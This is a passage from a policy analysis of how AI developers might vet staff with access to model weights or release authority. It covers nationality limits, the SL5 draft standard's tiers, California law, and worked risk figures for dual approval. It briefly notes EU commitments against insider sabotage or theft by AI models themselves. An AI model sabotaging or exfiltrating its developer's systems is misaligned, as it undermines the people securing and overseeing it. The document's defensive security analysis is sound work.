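About a week before the letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 had suggested a different approach. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to secure the companies' most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". That help could include searches of government records closed to private employers. Just Security still described it as a possibility, not a service that companies were receiving.

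### Whether to exclude people by nationality

Some officials in the Trump administration see Chinese nationals working at AI companies as a national security weakness, and allege that some of them share secrets with Beijing. There is a reasonable argument for stricter limits on foreign staff. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can threaten relatives still in China. An American investigator has little chance of examining bank or police records there. If vetting is least reliable for the people a foreign state can most easily pressure, an employer might sensibly keep them away from its most dangerous assets, even though nearly all of them are honest.

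The usual objection to a nationality rule is that US companies would lose talent. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. This overstates how many people a nationality rule would affect, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Just Security also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. Of the AI researchers educated there, 72% now work at American institutions. If US companies rejected them, many could join Chinese competitors, which already recruit actively.

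Exclusion also penalises people for where they were born, which is weak evidence of how they will behave. Federal law generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and often from preferring citizens to other authorised workers, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A developer that chose on its own initiative to refuse all Chinese applicants could therefore be sued. People who were hired anyway might conclude that their colleagues suspected them, and hesitate to report a problem or disclose a relative abroad.

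How strong the security argument is depends on how well investigators can find signs of disloyalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are foreign nationals, and that 1 in 1,000 foreign nationals and 1 in 5,000 citizens secretly work for another government. The expected number of spies is then 0.3 among the foreign staff and 0.14 among the citizens. Excluding every foreign national would remove about 68% of the expected spies, but it would also exclude 999 honest people for each spy.

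Now suppose the developer instead reviews everyone's foreign contacts, payments and outside work. If the review flagged 80% of spies and 2% of honest people, it would catch more spies than exclusion and send only about 20 honest people for further investigation. But if spies hid their ties well enough that it flagged only 20% of them, exclusion would catch more than three times as many. Someone who expects mostly well-trained agents can therefore favour exclusion without believing that foreigners are generally disloyal, while someone who expects people like Ding, with companies and investors, has good reason to prefer the review.

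Excluding foreign nationals looks less effective once foreign governments adapt to it. The spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen were Americans, as was Glenn Duffie Shriver, who tried to infiltrate the CIA. If an AI developer employed only citizens, a foreign service would put more effort into recruiting them.

Limits based on legal status can also miss the people they are meant to stop. US export rules generally do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so an ordinary deemed-export restriction would probably not have applied to him. A rule broad enough to cover him would also have covered many other people who have settled permanently in the country.

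### Technology control plans

Just Security proposes that AI developers use a *technology control plan* instead of a general ban. The plan sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and on what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. At an AI developer, it would record what staff ask an internal model and what the model produces, because a log of opened files would not show that a model had generated something controlled.

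One provision in the arms export rules requires certain employers to screen for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. Employers can consider evidence of such contacts without assuming that everyone of the same nationality poses the same risk.

But this approach does not fully remove nationality from vetting. A Chinese researcher who phones her mother every Sunday is in continuing contact with a Chinese citizen. If screeners count that against her, they will flag almost every Chinese employee and hardly any others. The BBC made a similar mistake with Stephen Peet, whose brother lived in East Germany. A fairer review would ask Chinese and American employees alike whether a contact works for a foreign government, gives them money or instructions, or takes an unusual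 interest in their job.

Just Security suggests basing the depth of each check on how much harm a person's access could do. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber dangers, would undergo a review of their contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face closer scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4, the government's guidelines for security clearances.

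These groups are based on access to technology, so a company that followed them literally might give its lightest check to the executive who approves a launch or the editor of a system card. Scaling scrutiny to potential harm would justify a much deeper check on such people, which should cover their shareholdings and any ties to competitors or foreign governments.

Companies may find it hard to apply the deepest check to their most senior people. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk that an executive might be compromised by a spy, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. His figure is an impression, and he thought the biggest technology companies were usually better prepared. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, said that security teams "don't have a veto" over how executives behave.

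A control plan also cannot override export laws. If a role requires controlled technology, the company may need a licence for the employee, who cannot do that work while the application is pending. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to access technical data covered by the arms-export rules. Just Security therefore accepts that developers may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to elicit weapons information, regardless of their contacts and conduct.

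This would be a much smaller exclusion than the one in June, but it would still affect safety work. If the best person to judge a biological test were a Chinese national, the company would have to rely on someone else's judgement or show her a version without the controlled details. A second reviewer would then be especially useful, because the company could not ask its own expert to check the full results.

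### Secret checks under Californian law

Most leading US AI developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits how they can investigate staff. The Act applies when an employer pays an outside agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. Before ordering the report, the employer must tell the person in writing what the enquiry will cover and get written permission. The person can also ask for a copy.

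The Act allows an employer to check someone for foreign influence, but makes it difficult to do so secretly. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking at all. He argued that job candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment, because a real agent could learn from it which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed, and any informant it named could be in danger.

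This objection applies mostly to routine checks. The Act's notice and permission rules generally do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects someone of wrongdoing. OpenAI therefore did not need Alfozan's permission to hire an outside investigator to look into him after it found the recorder. A company can also avoid some of the Act's duties by using its own staff, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting people with counter-intelligence experience. Other state privacy and employment laws still apply to in-house enquiries.

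Just Security suggests two ways to reduce the conflict. Congress could override the relevant procedures only for a defined group of sensitive AI jobs. Or the federal government could carry out the checks under Memorandum 11, keep the sensitive information, and give the company only a recommendation about access.

The second proposal closely resembles MI5's arrangement with the BBC. An AI developer that received a recommendation without reasons could not judge it properly. It might reject a good safety researcher because an official had confused two people with similar names, and the researcher, like many of the BBC's applicants, might have no chance to correct the mistake. The government would also gain influence over who decides on releases at companies it was trying to regulate or buy from.

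A narrower exception could protect sources without bringing back that kind of secrecy. The company would tell every candidate for a sensitive post that it checks for foreign influence, and ask for consent. If the check produced an adverse finding, the candidate would learn its substance, such as an alleged payment from a named company, but not the informant's identity or the full report. A reviewer with a security clearance, employed by neither the company nor the investigating agency, would read the rest and hear the candidate's reply. An innocent candidate could use evidence such as a bank statement to dispute the allegation. A guilty one would also learn something from the disclosure, though probably less than from the full report.

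## What the SL5 draft standard would require of AI developers

Three months before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published a draft security standard that would put every post at an AI developer into one of five tiers, each with its own depth of vetting. The draft is mainly about keeping model weights away from foreign states, so it applies directly to access to secrets and only indirectly to release authority. Some of its controls would work for releases with small changes.

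### A standard written against foreign states

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, defined in 2024 for protecting model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for several years with up to $1 billion on a single operation. The standard mainly concerns a developer that is close to automating AI research, because its models would be worth stealing or sabotaging even if it never sold them.

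The draft aims to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "covered models" and related research, software, inputs and outputs. A model is covered if it passes a capability threshold that the developer sets. An unapproved edit to a system prompt arguably violates integrity, because it alters an input to the model. But an executive who approves a dangerous model in bad faith can harm the public while the weights stay secret, unaltered and available, which meets all three aims.

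The draft has six authors. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the taskforce as an institute project led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. Security engineers from AI developers took part, and the acknowledgements thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer. The authors add that being thanked does not imply endorsing the contents.

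No developer has to follow the draft, which covers only measures that take years to prepare. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each control, it reprints NIST's text and adds guidance for AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues' *About* (2026), a page from a web edition of the standard, still lists the draft as version 0.1 after an update on 4 June.

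### What each tier would involve

The tiers, called Sensitivity Levels (SenLs), run from SenL-1, for people with ordinary access to company systems, to SenL-5, for the custodians of model weights. Employees of outside suppliers who develop critical components also receive a level.

Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. Obligations increase with each tier.

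| Tier | Screening | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

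The interviews cover character and reliability, so they could reveal a careless person as well as a disloyal one. The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Someone at SenL-1 would have four repeat checks in six years and someone at SenL-5 would have five, so the tiers differ much more in the depth of a check than in its frequency. A promotion to a higher tier or a warning from monitoring would also prompt a new check.

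Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits in the two lowest tiers to close observation of how a custodian uses the most restricted systems. An insider threat programme combines security, legal and personnel staff, and can suspend someone's access when signs of risk appear. According to NIST, personnel records are especially important for this work because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime.

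A safety reviewer who argues with the launch team for a month about a failed test and complains to her manager that nobody listens shows both signs. A developer that adopted this control would need to prevent the launch team from triggering a suspension.

Custodians would also work under a two-person rule. Anyone not at SenL-5 would need an escort to enter the rooms that hold protected systems, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. At least one SenL-5 custodian would have to help authorise any operation on the weights. Under the draft, technology should enforce this, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. That would be a stronger barrier than xAI's review in May 2025, which someone got around.

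The draft leaves the exact definitions of the tiers to a separate November 2025 document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, says in a Hacker News comment posted as luiscosio that the framework is part of the task force's published work. He describes it as a way to label a company's assets, including weights, training data, evaluation sets and "deployment configs", by sensitivity and to attach rules on access, logging and two-person approval to each label.

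### Rating a post by access or by possible damage

The draft assigns every post a tier "based on access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure". NIST's explanation of the control that the draft extends refers instead to the federal system that rates a post by the damage its holder's misconduct could do. OPM used that system for posts at Voice of America's parent agency.

The two methods give similar results for a person who looks after weights, because their access makes the damage possible. They can give very different results for people whose power lies in making decisions. The table below compares five posts at an imaginary AI developer, using invented ratings. The access ratings use the draft's general criterion. The damage ratings, also from 1 to 5, reflect how many people a single dishonest act could affect and how hard the act would be to detect and to undo.

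| Post | What the holder can reach | By access | What the holder could do alone | By damage |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Release approver | Test reports and the approval system | 2 | Release a dangerous model to every user | 5 |
| System-prompt editor | Instructions of the live model, but not its weights | 3 | Slant answers until someone notices | 4 |
| System-card editor | Draft reports and test summaries | 1 | Omit a result that customers and regulators need | 4 |
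| Safety reviewer | Unreleased models, through a test interface | 3 | Pass a model that failed, or block an urgent repair | 4 |
| Weight custodian | The weights themselves | 5 | Copy weights that nobody can recall | 5 |

At SenL-2, the release approver would sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. She would not have to report foreign contacts or a second job, and nobody would interview her referees. If a competitor were secretly paying her to delay models, the routine checks at her tier would probably miss it. The system-card editor would get the lightest check of the five, even though an omission from a system card may be the hardest of these harms to discover.

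A generous reading of the draft would narrow the gap. If a company counted its approval system as security-critical infrastructure, the approver would face stricter vetting. The prompt editor would too if the company treated the system prompt as one of Cosio's "deployment configs" and labelled it highly sensitive. But a scheme based on labelling assets does not easily cover someone, such as a senior executive, who can read a file and tell colleagues to go ahead without access to any restricted system.

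Still, there are good reasons to rate by access. A company can check access in its own permission records, and two assessors will usually agree on it. Rating by potential damage requires judgement, which people can skew. At Voice of America's parent agency, staff often chose the label that the hiring manager wanted. An imaginative assessor can also think of a way for almost any engineer to cause a disaster, which would put most of the company in the top tier.

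Damage ratings, unlike access ratings, have the advantage of falling when a company improves its procedures. If software blocked a system prompt from loading without a second person's approval, the prompt editor could do much less harm alone, and her rating might drop from 4 to 2. The company could then vet her less intrusively, even though her access would be the same.

A developer can rate each post by both methods and apply the higher rating, much as federal agencies already rate posts for both risk and sensitivity. This would be compatible with the SL5 draft standard, which presents its guidance as an addition to NIST's requirements, not a replacement. The draft also tells companies to review a post's tier each year and whenever the post's duties change significantly.

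The higher rating should determine how deep a check goes, but what it covers still has to suit the post. A custodian's travel plans may matter because a foreign intelligence service could approach him abroad. For a release approver, shareholdings and outside offers matter more, but the draft's list of obligations does not mention shareholdings. NIST's text lists conflict-of-interest agreements among the documents that staff may have to sign, so a company could require one from approvers without inventing a new control.

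### How much protection a second approver adds

Under the draft, each developer decides which actions two people must authorise, with an emphasis on covered models and the keys that protect them. A developer could therefore include releases, prompt changes and cuts to a system card. The benefit would depend on how independent the two approvers are.

The probability that both approvers are disloyal is:

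P(both disloyal) = P(first disloyal) × P(second disloyal, given that the first is)

If each of two approvers independently has a 0.001 probability of being disloyal, the probability that both are disloyal is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000. Under these assumptions, requiring a second signature makes a corrupt approval a thousand times less likely.

If the two approvers joined together from the same former employer, and there is a 20% chance that one is disloyal whenever the other is, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. This is one-fifth of the risk with one approver, but 200 times the risk with two independent approvers.

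A shared manager can remove the benefit almost entirely. Suppose that the approvers themselves are independent, but both report to a manager who has a 0.001 probability of being disloyal and who can make them both sign. A corrupt approval is then possible if the manager is disloyal, or if the manager is loyal and both approvers are disloyal:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

This is about 1 in 999, slightly worse than one approver who answers to nobody. Better vetting that halved the probability that each approver is disloyal would leave the total at about 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the risk comes from the manager. The company would gain far more by vetting the manager or by having one approver report to someone else. Real managers cannot always force a signature. If this one succeeded only a tenth of the time, the risk would be about 1 in 9,900, which is much better than with a single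 approver but about 100 times worse than with two independent ones.

Test results can create the same dependence without any conspiracy. If somebody falsifies the results for an unsafe model, two honest approvers who rely on them will both approve it. If one person could do that undetected, and is disloyal with probability 0.001, the risk is again about 1 in 1,000. This matters more for releases than for opening a vault, because custodians can see what their colleagues are doing, while an approver usually sees only what the testers wrote. At least one approver should be able to have different people repeat important tests.

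Who picks the second approver also matters. In a group of 50 people with the same independent 0.001 risk, the chance that at least two are disloyal is about 1 in 840. If approvers could choose their partners, two disloyal people who knew of each other could sign a release together. If software assigned partners at random, those two would rarely be paired. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion, which has a similar effect if the approvers cannot arrange the rota themselves.

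A second approver also helps against carelessness, again provided that the two review independently. If each approver overlooks a serious flaw 10% of the time and they work separately, both overlook it 1% of the time. If the second reads only a summary by the first, and so misses 80% of the flaws that the first missed, both overlook it 8% of the time, although the signed form looks the same.

Safety arguments for requiring two approvals tend to omit that either approver can block a release. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.999², or about 1 in 500. The rule therefore nearly doubles the chance that a hostile person can block a good model or an urgent repair. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where safety requires an immediate response. A developer could let one person restore an earlier, tested version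 of a system prompt but require two people to approve anything new. It could also require anyone who refuses approval to record the reason, and refer the dispute to a third person whom neither approver chose.

### Whether a private company can vet well enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their five tiers the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances. But the first major uncertainty they list is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 at all, or whether governments have to help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They cite the limits of private vetting as a reason to require dual authorisation, so that one undetected agent cannot act alone.

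A Private SF-86 might not expose an agent sent by an adversary with $1 billion. The adversary can give the agent a real degree, a real career and referees who honestly admire the agent's work, so the agent could answer questions about all of these truthfully. The company cannot search intelligence files for the agent's contact with the adversary, and an agent who lies about it on the form may face nothing worse than dismissal.

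In the June edition of the standard, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* gives this uncertainty more prominence. It calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research and describes two routes. In a formal partnership, the government would investigate staff and decide whether they pass. This would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. A company could instead use the SenL tiers on its own, though they would work much better with information from the government. The revised guidance no longer mentions the Private SF-86. It also begins with people who have unescorted access to the "weight enclaves", the isolated systems that hold covered models. If anything, this ties vetting more closely to access than the March text did.

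*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of priorities for the whole field, contains the broadest request for government help. It draws on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, 14 of whom scored the proposals at a workshop. Enhanced government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The experts apparently thought the checks worth the effort, but less important than measures such as a national strategy to deter the theft of AI technology.

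The agenda asks the government to adapt its facility and personnel clearances for private AI developers. Officials could extend full clearances to researchers in sensitive posts, or carry out a narrower investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The agenda also asks for:

- laws that say which companies must comply, how the government will enforce the rules, and how it will protect companies' trade secrets
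- unclassified warnings about how foreign services try to recruit or place people at AI developers
- help for companies in setting up and running facility clearances
- legal authority to use parts of the clearance system in private employment

Most of this agenda concerns people with access to weights, code and research secrets and, like the SL5 draft, doesn't cover the people who decide what to release. The exception is the facility clearance, which applies to the senior managers who run a company even if they never work with its models. A developer that wanted government help vetting the people who decide on releases would get more from the facility clearance than from clearances for its researchers.

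The two documents agree that private vetting is too weak, but they are not independent sources. The SL5 draft thanks three of the agenda's authors, Gil Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina, for contributing to it. Gekker and Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. The agenda discloses this and lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, such as those on audits and standards. Background checks are not on that list, and independent reviewers assessed the agenda, so there is little reason to suspect a commercial motive behind its advice on vetting. Still, the overlap means that a small group of specialists has written much of the advice.

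They also disagree about timing. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues estimate that this will take at least five years and active support from national security agencies, compared with about one year for Security Level 3, which protects against moderately sophisticated attackers. Developers can improve their control of releases sooner, because much of the time goes into secure buildings and new chips, and a company needs neither to have its release approvers report to different managers.

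### What regulators and developers say about screening

The draft specifies forms, tiers and intervals in unusual detail. Existing rules on insiders leave far more for the developer to decide, as Delaney and colleagues found when they compared three sets of rules on the internal use of AI models.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by AI models themselves. They must also describe all the security measures they have put in place to the European AI Office, including any staff screening. Because the commitment mentions sabotage, it covers more than theft, but it may still not cover a corrupt approval.

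California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, and to follow their own plans. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. A company could therefore comply with a minimal vetting programme, as long as it described the programme accurately and carried it out.

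Developers' policies mention the problem more often than they describe measures against it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. The conflict-of-interest rules in Anthropic's policy cover external reviewers but not the two officials who approve a release. Either company may screen the people who approve releases but keep its methods private, because a spy could use the details to prepare.

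To get round this secrecy, Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report to regulators, in a confidential annex, how they vet staff, how many security violations they have recorded, and how many people have each level of access. They acknowledge that their advice on insiders goes beyond current industry practice. Their proposal, like the SL5 tiers, groups people by access. A regulator interested in releases would also want to know how many people can release a model or change a system prompt without a second approval. A company could publish that number with little risk, and its customers might find it more informative than a general promise to take insider threats seriously.

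### Cost, privacy and the effect on hiring

If a developer applied the draft to everyone, much of the money would go to vetting people who pose little danger. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 900 at SenL-1 and 100 at SenL-5. Each year it would run about 600 repeat checks in the lowest tier and 92 in the highest, or roughly 13 a week in total. The SenL-1 checks would be simpler, but each would still involve a long disclosure form. A company worried about releases would probably do better to spend the money on good interviews and financial checks for the few dozen people who can approve, edit or suppress something important.

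The draft already requires a new check when somebody moves to a higher tier. One reason to check everyone fully from the start is that a foreign service may place someone in a junior job and wait for a promotion. The new check deals with most of this problem without requiring a full disclosure form from employees such as catering staff.

Vetting would also intrude heavily on employees' privacy. A government-style investigation, as the agenda describes it, covers patterns of mental health treatment and social media. An employer that holds such information can misuse or lose it. Unlike a federal investigator, the employer also decides a private researcher's pay and promotion. An outside investigator could reduce this problem by keeping the file and giving the company only the relevant findings. NIST warns that using personnel records to look for insider threats could raise significant privacy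 concerns, and advises companies to involve lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the monitoring they want is feasible under strict state laws such as those of California and Illinois.

Gekker and colleagues warn that excessively strict personnel security can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people, but they do not measure either effect. A researcher with several offers may well prefer a company that does not ask about her debts. If every major developer used similar checks, she could not avoid them by joining a rival in the same country, though she could still go to a university or move abroad. The draft leaves open what would count as an equivalent check for people who are not US citizens or who work in offices overseas.

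Slow vetting can keep a new approver from starting work. The draft allows provisional access if the company adds other safeguards. For a release approver, the obvious safeguard is to count her approval only when two colleagues who have passed vetting also approve, so that she can learn the job without weakening the rule. Gekker and colleagues also caution that strict rules can create single points of failure. If only two people are cleared to approve releases and one falls ill the week before a launch, the company will be tempted to let the other give both approvals.

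If a company extends SenL-5, the top tier, to safety staff, it should word that tier's restrictions on former employees carefully. A clause can reasonably stop a former custodian from describing how the weights are stored. If loosely worded, the same clause could stop a former safety reviewer from telling a regulator that the company had cut a failed test from a system card. The company should therefore write an exception for such reports into the agreement before anyone signs it.
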